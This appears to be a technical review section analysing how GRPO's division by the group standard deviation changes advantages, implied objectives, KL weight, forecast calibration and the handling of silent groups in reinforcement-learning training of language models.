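### Small differences at full size

Dividing by the standard deviation discards any information in the spread of a prompt's rewards. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for neat formatting. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. Most programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 hardly changes this result.

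*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a training failure of this kind. Its agents received a small extra reward for prediction on top of the task reward. In groups where every attempt failed and the extra reward caused most of the variation, normalization cancelled that reward's coefficient, so lowering the coefficient would not have weakened the reward's influence. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 in absolute value. They could be this large because the program normalized over every step of every attempt instead of over one total per attempt. The upper limit on a normalized advantage grows with the number of values pooled, and here it was about 14.

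Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can also cause problems when rewards are fractional. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations. One natural reward for a recommended title is the share of human repliers who named it. Suppose 40 people replied and only one of the policy's eight lists has a hit at a given position. The hit gets the same advantage whether one person named the title or all 40 did. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with this reward and the per-group divisor, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A Qwen model trained normally with the same reward once they controlled the length of its lists, so the divisor may have been only part of the cause. They settled on a reward of 0 or 1 for each title, for which the divisor can't become very small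 unless it is zero.

Dividing by $\sigma$ also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which GRPO keeps as a separate term of the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL weight of 0.04, which becomes an effective weight of $0.04\sigma$ in raw reward units, or about 0.028 for prompt A and 0.0028 for prompt B. The smaller weight corrects an excessive penalty if B's scores are compressed tenfold, but if B's responses really are nearly equal in quality, the policy may drift ten times as readily for the same small improvement.

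### The update for right-or-wrong rewards

Rewards of 0 and 1 leave less room for such distortion. Suppose that $k$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct, with at least one correct and one incorrect. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The advantages then take only two values:

$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

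The less common outcome has the advantage that is larger in magnitude. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) points out that the total positive and negative advantages balance, because $k A_+$ and $(G-k)\,|A_-|$ both equal $G\sigma$.

These advantages lead directly to the update formula from the previous section. With $s_i$ again the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ its averages over the correct and incorrect responses,

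$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\big(k A_+\, \bar s_+ - (G-k)\,|A_-|\, \bar s_-\big) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. For groups of eight, the numbers are:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Factor with division ($\sigma$) | Factor without division ($\sigma^2$) |
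|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The division therefore doesn't weight all prompts equally, but it does make the factor shrink more slowly as groups become more lopsided. A group with one correct response has 66% of the factor of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

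Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, had already derived the large-group version, in which a prompt with success rate $p$ is weighted by a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. They object that even $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is too small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. They argue that if the policy solves a problem once in ten attempts, training should take advantage of that success. They propose removing the factor, which amounts to dividing the centered rewards by the group's variance instead of its standard deviation. Whether very hard or very easy prompts deserve more weight depends on what training is meant to maximize. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO's division changes the objective from the success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

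Bay and Yearick leave out PPO's clipping. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the finite-group formula with clipping included. The result has the same factor $\sigma$, here multiplying the difference between the average clipped probability ratios of the correct and incorrect responses.

Bay and Yearick also describe $\sigma$ as exactly the size of the update. That is true for the simplified policy in their training experiment, which has one parameter per prompt, so that $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of this difference varies. If the individual gradients are orthogonal and all have length $\ell$, then

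$$\|\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\| = \ell\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{G-k}} = \frac{\ell}{\sigma\sqrt{G}},$$

and the whole update has length $\ell/\sqrt{G}$ for every $k$. This agrees with the equal sum of squared advantages. A lopsided group's update is then no shorter than an evenly split group's, but more of it is noise, because one of its two averages rests on very few responses. The factor $\sigma$ is a better guide to how much useful signal the update contains, averaged over many groups, than to the length of any single update.

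The identity also holds only when rewards take just two values. With other rewards, the division can change the policy that training converges to. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives an example where a diversity bonus makes the policy settle on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, the predicted share of one answer is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695.

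### The standard deviation as a step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division makes optimization faster. Their argument depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the curvature never exceeds $L$, moving by $1/L$ times the gradient is guaranteed to improve the objective, while a much longer step might overshoot. Where the curvature is low, longer steps are safe.

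They analyze a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of responses to each question, exactly one of which is correct. Each response $j$ to question $i$ has a fixed vector of features $x_{ij}$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{x_{ij}\cdot\theta}$. This is a log-linear policy. Let $p_i$ be the success rate on question $i$, $J_i$ the expected reward (which equals $p_i$), $V_i = p_i(1-p_i)$ the variance of the reward, and $X$ an upper limit on the size of the features. Their central lemma bounds the curvature by the reward variance:

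$$\|\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\| \le 4X^2\, V_i.$$

The bound on the curvature is about five times lower for a question with a 5% success rate than for one with a 50% success rate. With exact gradients, GRPO's update for a question is $\nabla J_i/\sqrt{V_i}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{V_i}$ gives each question its own step size, which is larger where the bound is lower.

Ge and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{V_i}$, although the lemma might seem to call for $V_i$ itself, because a step can carry the policy to a point where the reward variance is higher. They bound the curvature by $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sqrt{V_i}$ within a distance of $\sqrt{V_i}/X$ from the current parameters, and GRPO's steps stay within that distance. But another of their lemmas shows that $V_i$ can change only by a fixed factor over any fixed distance. A step proportional to $1/V_i$ would therefore also be safe with a suitable learning rate,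 and would guarantee more progress than GRPO's on questions with very low or very high success rates. The curvature argument supports longer steps on such questions, but it fits the proposal in *DisCO* at least as well as it fits dividing by the standard deviation.

For the convergence comparison, each step trains on one question, chosen at random from $n$. Ge and colleagues also assume that the features of different questions are orthogonal, so that training on one question has no effect on the others. The guaranteed expected improvement in $J_i$ per step is then

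$$\frac{\|\nabla J_i\|^2}{2nX^2}\ \text{ without the division}, \qquad \frac{\|\nabla J_i\|^2}{5nX^2\,C_i}\ \text{ with it},$$

where $C_i$ is an upper bound on the standard deviation $\sqrt{V_i}$. If $C_i$ equals the standard deviation, GRPO has the better guarantee when this is below 0.4, which means a success rate below 20% or above 80%. At 50%, its guarantee is a fifth lower.

Over a run of $T$ steps, both methods have an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient that they reach. GRPO's average bound is lower if

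$$C(T) = \frac{5}{2} \times \big(\text{average standard deviation over questions and steps}\big) < 1,$$

so the average standard deviation has to be below 0.4. This condition is mild, because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is never above 0.5. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average would be 0.39 and $C(T)$ would be 0.98. A lower upper bound also does not prove faster training, since either method may do much better than its bound.

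Ge and colleagues also prove two theorems that don't assume orthogonality, but the one that includes the division applies only to IS-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. IS-GRPO selects each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation. The two effects cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the ordinary average reward. The theorem therefore supports adapting the step size to each question, but only when questions are selected in a way that cancels the change in their weights.

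### How well the assumptions hold in training runs

The main lemma holds without the assumption of a single correct answer, which looks unrealistic because a mathematics problem has many correct solutions. The proof uses the derivatives of $J_i$ with respect to the scores $x_{ij}\cdot\theta$. The positive derivatives add up to $V_i$ and the negative ones to $-V_i$ however many responses are correct, so the same bound follows.

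The log-linear policy is a bigger simplification. In a neural network, the features change during training, which adds another term to the curvature. This term also shrinks as $V_i$ does if the network's second derivatives are bounded, but its constant factor could differ greatly between prompts with short answers and prompts with long ones. Reward variance would then be a poor guide to which prompt has the higher curvature.

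Ge and colleagues therefore measured the relationship on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Finding the true curvature of a language model takes a lot of computation, so they used the diagonal of the Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients of the log-probabilities of sampled responses. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and about zero when they measured them at different points. The correlation of 0.41 is moderate and in the direction that the lemma suggests. However, the Fisher information of the responses doesn't involve the reward, and part of the correlation may arise because a policy that is confident about a prompt tends to have small gradients and to give the same answer every time.

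The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. Before training, the model's internal representations of different questions had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.09, where 0 means orthogonal. Gradients for different questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were also nearly orthogonal at first, but they overlapped more as training continued, and the standard deviation of their cosines reached about 0.13. If orthogonality were exact, the policy would learn nothing about one question from another, so it could not improve on new questions.

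Assuming exact gradients leaves out the main risk of a small divisor, which is that it amplifies errors in the reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a normalized gradient estimate, and this bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Suppose a reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is about 7% of the standard deviation for prompt A and 71% for prompt B, and the division makes an error on B count ten times as much as an equal error on A. Low curvature might justify a longer step on B, but only if the gradient estimate for B is reliable.

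The condition on $C(T)$ held in the training runs. On GSM8K, $C(T)$ stayed below 1 throughout and ended at 0.28 for the easier questions and 0.45 for the harder ones. In an IS-GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it began above 1 and ended at 0.47. The high starting value was probably because the program initially set every question's standard deviation to the highest possible value. Solved questions lower the average, although they usually contribute no gradient under any of the methods. On GSM8K, $C(T)$ was already below 1 during the first 100 steps, when models trained with and without the division performed alike, so the condition doesn't predict when the division will help.

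Ge and colleagues suggest that the division matters only when the standard deviations of the prompts that still produce a gradient differ enough. Even then, its effect is much smaller in practice than in the theory, where the step size can grow without limit as the variance approaches zero. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 and 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33 and the largest is 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. With the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor can reach 4.

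## Does dividing by the standard deviation favour the wrong prompts?

Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that dividing by each group's standard deviation favours the wrong questions, those the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. The rewards for such a question are almost all equal, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the question extra weight in the update. They contrast this with the more common practice of computing one standard deviation over the whole batch.

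*DisCO* argues nearly the opposite, that GRPO gives very hard and very easy questions too little weight even after dividing by the standard deviation. Both papers describe the same update correctly, but they compare its weights with different reference points.

### The objective after the division

Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1. In a very large group, the mean reward is close to $p$, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and no single response affects either number noticeably. The mean is then an ordinary baseline and the divisor a constant, so the expected update is

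$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The last step follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while the update without the division raises the average of $p$.

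The derivative of the arcsine objective is the difficulty weight, which measures how much a small gain in a prompt's success rate counts. The weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the weight is 1 for every prompt. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the arcsine objective and raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10, although both add the same amount to the average success rate.

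The weights matter when prompts share parameters and an update that helps one prompt hurts another. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 53% and lower it on another from 5% to 3%. The average success rate would rise, but the arcsine objective would fall, gaining 0.06 on the first prompt and losing 0.10 on the second, so GRPO would favor the reverse update.

*DisCO* measures weight relative to $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses. The expected value of this difference is $\nabla_\theta p/(p(1-p))$, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the update above. On this scale, a prompt with a 5% success rate has 0.44 times the weight of a prompt at 50%. Measured relative to the gradient of the success rate, the same prompt has 2.3 times the weight. The second scale is the right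 one for a developer who wants the highest average success rate, because equal weights on it give exactly the gradient of that average.

Real groups are much smaller than this limit assumes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for any group size. Take one response in a group of $G$, and let $s$ be the number of correct responses among the others. Write $b_s$ for its advantage if it is correct and $a_s$ for its advantage if it is wrong. The other responses are independent of this one, so for a given $s$ the number $a_s$ acts as a baseline, and only the difference $b_s - a_s$ affects the expected gradient. Averaging over $s$ gives the difficulty weight

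$$w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} \binom{G-1}{s}\, p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s}\, (b_s - a_s).$$

With GRPO's advantages and groups of eight, $b_s - a_s$ is 2.65 if the other seven responses are all wrong or all correct, and 1.77 if they are split three to four. The resulting weight is 1.86 at a success rate of 50% and 2.47 at 5%, and it can't exceed 2.65. A prompt at 5% therefore counts 1.3 times as much as a prompt at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the large-group limit. The bias that Liu and colleagues describe exists at this group size but is much weaker than under the arcsine formula.

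### Objectives implied by other divisors

The same reasoning can start from an objective and arrive at an advantage. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the recipe. Choose a differentiable function $F$ of the success rate, and set the advantage of a response with reward $r$ to $F'(\mu)\,(r - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. For large groups, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, training then raises the average of $F(p)$. With $\sigma$ for the group standard deviation, some common choices are:

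| Advantage | Objective | Weight at 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r-\mu$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| $(r-\mu)/\sigma^2$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| $(r-\mu)/\mu$ | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| $(1-\mu)(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | $\arcsin\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. *DisCO* proposes the weighting in the $\sigma^2$ row, which weights the extremes more heavily than GRPO does. The last row multiplies GRPO's advantages by the failure rate, a common way of emphasizing hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret its square-root term as a regularizer that encourages the policy to keep exploring by leaving some probability on wrong responses.

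Dividing by the group mean gives an objective of $\log p$, for which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case with a series expansion:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore means maximizing the chance of success in one attempt, plus half the chance of at least one success in two attempts, plus a third of the chance in three, and so on. Training on the expected reward keeps only the first term, although the later terms matter most for prompts that the policy rarely solves.

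A finite group can't cover the whole series. *RL2ML* (2026) describes an estimator that averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses and skips groups that have none. With $N$ responses, it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first $N$ terms. Its difficulty weight is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which for groups of eight is 6.7 at a success rate of 5% and 2.0 at 50%. This still favors hard prompts more than GRPO does. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions the model writes itself, divides by the mean for this reason. Its early runs showed no large or consistent advantage over GRPO's divisor, but they were not a controlled comparison.

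Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to $p$ itself. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task. They also point out that maximizing $\log p$ is maximum likelihood in the usual sense only if a question has a single correct response. With one question, the same policies maximize every increasing $F$, and a policy flexible enough to answer all questions correctly would maximize all the objectives at once. But a real policy has limited capacity and training time, so the weights can still affect which questions it learns to answer.

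Statisticians have long used the arcsine to analyze proportions because the variance of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\mu}$ is about $1/G$ whatever the success rate. This fits the observation that GRPO's division equalizes the noise from different prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether the division also makes training more stable.

### How much of the gradient moves to the extremes

The size of the effect depends on how many prompts are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick estimate it for Big-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems, using 215,608 problems for which the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts is known. The model never solved 4.0% of them and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick give each problem a gradient of size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it, and then add up the shares:

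| Share of the total gradient | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 10% or above 90%, large groups | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Success rate from 40% to 60%, large groups | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Success rate below 10% or above 90%, groups of eight, simulated run | 14.3% | 17.0% |

Dividing by the standard deviation nearly doubles the share of the extreme problems in the large-group limit, but raises it by less than three percentage points with groups of eight. In small groups, the answers to such problems are often all right or all wrong, and those groups contribute nothing with or without the division.

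The last row comes from a simulation with 6,000 prompts, whose initial success rates were drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation used a toy policy with one parameter per prompt, not a language model. Training on one prompt had no effect on any other, so extra weight on the hard prompts could not reduce success on the rest. The undivided update is also at most half as large as the divided one for every prompt, since $\sigma$ never exceeds 0.5. Some of the gap would therefore come from slower training overall if both versions used the same learning rate.

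### Distortion or useful pressure

If the goal is average accuracy, the unequal weights distort training. The same improvement counts equally on a half-solved problem and a nearly unsolved one, so training should focus on the problems where accuracy can improve most. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a cycle that could make the distortion worse in runs that mix several tasks. After normalization, tasks on which the policy's responses vary little produce the strongest and most consistent gradients. The policy then improves on those tasks, its responses to them vary even less, and the other tasks receive a shrinking share of the learning signal.

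Extra weight on hard prompts also gives the checker's mistakes more influence. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers. About two thirds of the accepted responses are then wrong on a prompt that the policy truly solves 1% of the time, compared with about 2% on a prompt it solves half the time.

The counterargument is that a model has the most left to learn from hard prompts, and that training on average accuracy neglects them. In the toy policy, without dividing by the standard deviation, the gradient for a prompt with a 5% success rate is a fifth of that for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Some methods deliberately give hard prompts more weight. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) does so by sampling more responses to them, and shows that an idealized version of its schedule has a gradient proportional to that of $\log p$. The number of responses to each prompt can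 therefore change the objective, as dividing by the standard deviation can.

Bay and Yearick say the right choice depends on whether the developer cares most about average accuracy, progress on hard prompts or compute use. They leave open whether extra weight on the hardest prompts helps a model with problems outside its training range.

GRPO gives as much weight to prompts with a 95% success rate as to those with a 5% success rate, so the argument for emphasizing hard prompts supports only half of what it does. Dividing by the group mean or multiplying by the failure rate would emphasize hard prompts without also emphasizing those the policy has nearly solved. The weight on easy prompts needs a separate justification, which might be that an application needs high reliability, since going from 95% to 99% cuts failures to a fifth.

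### Near-ties in graded rewards

Near-ties are a bigger concern with graded scores, whose spread within a group can be arbitrarily small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on writing and instruction-following tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. Each reward combines a judge model's overall score, its verdicts on a checklist written for the prompt, and automatic checks of requirements such as length.

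The quality gap is ten times as large in a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 as in a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. But after GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

As with prompt B, the division also inflates errors in the scores, an effect that *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) derives in general form. Suppose that the judge scores the worst response in each group 0.1 too high:

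| Rewards | Advantage of the worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | −1.18 | −0.09 | 1.27 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0.55, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |

The error hardly matters in the widely spread group, but in the near-tie it makes the policy reinforce the worst response and strongly discourage the middle one. Without the division, the error would still give the worst response a positive advantage, but of only 0.02.

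Judges do make errors of this kind. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. They chose prompts whose responses met different numbers of checkable requirements. Without automatic checks of these requirements, a response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, compared with 11.8% with the checks. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause these sign changes, but it scales up the affected advantages in groups with closely spaced scores.

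In their own training, Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the group mean and multiply the result by 6 for every prompt. In a diagnostic run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the versions with and without division by the standard deviation at first improved at similar rates. Later the undivided version improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a separate test of instruction following. This suggests that removing the division helps, but the evidence is limited because they report only training curves and used a different judge from their main experiments. The typical size of the advantages may also have differed between the two versions, since multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by about 0.17, although Adam should cancel most of such a difference.

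In the recommendation study by Li and colleagues, the reward is the share of repliers who named a title. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a title named by one replier the same advantage as a title named by all of them. That one vote may be mostly chance. Suppose that five people replied and that a fifth of all potential repliers would name a certain title. The share who actually named it has a standard error of 0.18, almost as much as the 0.2 that a single vote adds. The sign of a full-sized advantage can therefore depend on who happened to reply.

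They describe this amplification as a worst case. Their 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the group divisor than with a batch divisor, even when the reward was a share of votes. Near-ties can therefore do harm, but how much depends on how often they occur and how noisy the scores are.

### A different KL weight for each prompt

If the KL penalty is a separate term of the loss, the division also changes a prompt's effective KL weight from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the effective weight is 0.016 for the group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0.0016 for the near-tie.

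If the near-tie is mostly noise, GRPO does the opposite of what it should, because it relaxes the penalty most on the prompts where small errors can decide the ranking.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty's effective weight is 0.02 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.009 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. As the policy improves from 50% to 95% on a prompt during training, the penalty on that prompt therefore falls by more than half relative to the reward, even with $\beta$ fixed. No single value of $\beta$ can correct this for all prompts. Dividing each prompt's penalty by the same $\sigma$ as its rewards would restore the balance between reward and penalty within a prompt, but the prompts would still have unequal weights.

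### Overconfident forecasts

The division can also make a policy learn wrong answers. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast the probability of partly random events, such as the results of biological experiments. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so an unbiased policy gradient should produce calibrated forecasts.

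The first experiment used a simulated task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal policy that chose a forecast from 1% to 99%. GRPO drove the forecasts to 99% in every category where the event was more likely than not, and to 1% in the others. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation gave accurate probabilities.

The second task used real data. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given measurement in cells. Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened:

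| Method | Calibration error, simulated task | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, so it barely reflects the problem. GRPO was also somewhat worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

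This happens because all responses in a group face the same random outcome, which also determines the divisor. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance and that a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores higher by 0.13. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores lower by 0.41. The expected difference is $0.7 \times 0.13 - 0.3 \times 0.41$, or about −0.03, so without the division the update slightly favors the honest 70% forecast. With the division, the higher-scoring forecast always has an advantage of 1 and the other an advantage of −1. The 80% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so its expected advantage is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and the policy becomes more confident.

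Larger groups behave in the same way. Let $p$ now be the true probability of the event, and suppose that the policy's forecasts cluster around $q$ with a small spread $\delta$. If the event happens, the rewards have a standard deviation of about $\delta/q$, and a forecast that is higher by $\delta$ gains $\delta/q$. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation is about $\delta/(1-q)$, and the higher forecast loses the same amount. The expected gain from the higher forecast is therefore

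$$\delta\left(\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)\ \text{ without the division}, \qquad p - (1-p) = 2p - 1\ \text{ with it}.$$

Without the division, the gain reaches zero when $q = p$, and the forecasts settle there. Dividing makes the gain independent of $q$, so if the event is more likely than not, the policy keeps raising its forecasts until it reaches the highest one available, which matches the simulation. The slope of the reward cancels in this calculation, so replacing the logarithm with another smooth scoring rule wouldn't help.

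Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping in the simulated task and found it made no difference. The bias comes from giving the same prompt a different divisor for each outcome, so it doesn't affect questions with one fixed correct answer and a reward of 0 or 1. It could affect any task with graded rewards in which a group shares one noisy result.

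## What happens when a group is small or unanimous

A group whose responses all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient, with or without division by the standard deviation. Generating its responses still takes as much compute as generating any others.

### How often groups are silent

Take a prompt with success rate $p$ and rewards of 0 and 1. A group of $G$ independent responses is all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

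$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, this is under 1% for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 66% for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems, using the recorded success rates of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

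Drawing groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem gave 43%, so the formula describes real responses well. Bay and Yearick add that 11.2% of the problems are silent at any group size, because the model solved them in none or all of its attempts. This figure treats zero successes in 64 attempts as a success rate of exactly zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so large enough groups would contain a correct answer to some of these problems.

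The share of silent groups also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, it rose steadily because the policy mastered more prompts. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that 28% to 45% of groups were silent when they trained Qwen models on mathematics. Across 245 runs, the silent share early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which also affect accuracy in other ways, so silent groups may not have caused the differences in accuracy.

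### How large a group needs to be

Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group must be before GRPO's expected update reaches 95% of its size in the large-group limit. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, one at 10% needs 36, and one at 5% needs 69. With a group of eight, the expected update is 93% of its limiting size at a 50% success rate but only 54% at 5%. They conclude that a single group size works poorly for the hardest and easiest prompts.

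This conclusion takes the large-group limit, which is the arcsine objective, as the target. A developer who wants the highest average success rate has no reason to aim for it. The shortfall at a 5% success rate brings the prompt weights closer to equal, because it reduces the hard prompt's weight from 2.3 times that of a half-solved prompt to 1.3 times. Without the division, subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ of the full gradient at every success rate. Groups of 20 therefore get 95% of the gradient on every prompt, and smaller groups only scale all prompts down by the same factor. Larger groups do make the estimate for a hard prompt less noisy, but the figures of 11 and 69 don't measure noise.

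### Discarding and replacing silent groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. It uses 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. According to the paper, all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves, so without this step fewer prompts contribute to each update and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

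When the developers added this filter to their recipe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of their changes, but they added the filter last, so the result doesn't show how the filter alone would affect plain GRPO. They report that the extra sampling barely lengthened training, because the longest responses account for most of the waiting time and the run needed fewer steps.

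Other papers report smaller gains or none. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without the filter over the same number of updates. The filter raised average accuracy by 1.7 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, but it needed 2.9 and 2.4 times as many responses, respectively. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6 with the filter and 71.2 without it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare, but DAPO's rule removes only whole groups.

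### Learning from prompts the policy has already solved

Several papers from 2026 try to get a training signal from silent groups instead of discarding them. He et al. add made-up rewards to a silent group before computing its mean and standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the program adds six small positive rewards, each real response gets an advantage of −0.73. If all eight are correct, the added rewards are below 1 and each real response gets +0.73. Making wrong responses less likely and correct ones more likely raises the success rate on average, so for rewards of 0 and 1 the method mainly changes how much such prompts count. The update is also noisier, because it has no contrast between right and wrong responses to the same prompt. He et al. acknowledge that the added rewards introduce bias, and report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO.

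A similar trick gave mixed results in *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained only on problems the model had solved in all eight initial attempts. Compared with plain GRPO, adding three rewards of zero to each all-correct group raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 28.9 to 30.7 but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 38.7 to 35.9. Asking the policy to write deliberately wrong solutions, and including two in each group of eight, raised the scores to 31.5 and 41.2. The policy would rarely write such solutions when trying to answer correctly, so this update no longer estimates the gradient of its success rate.

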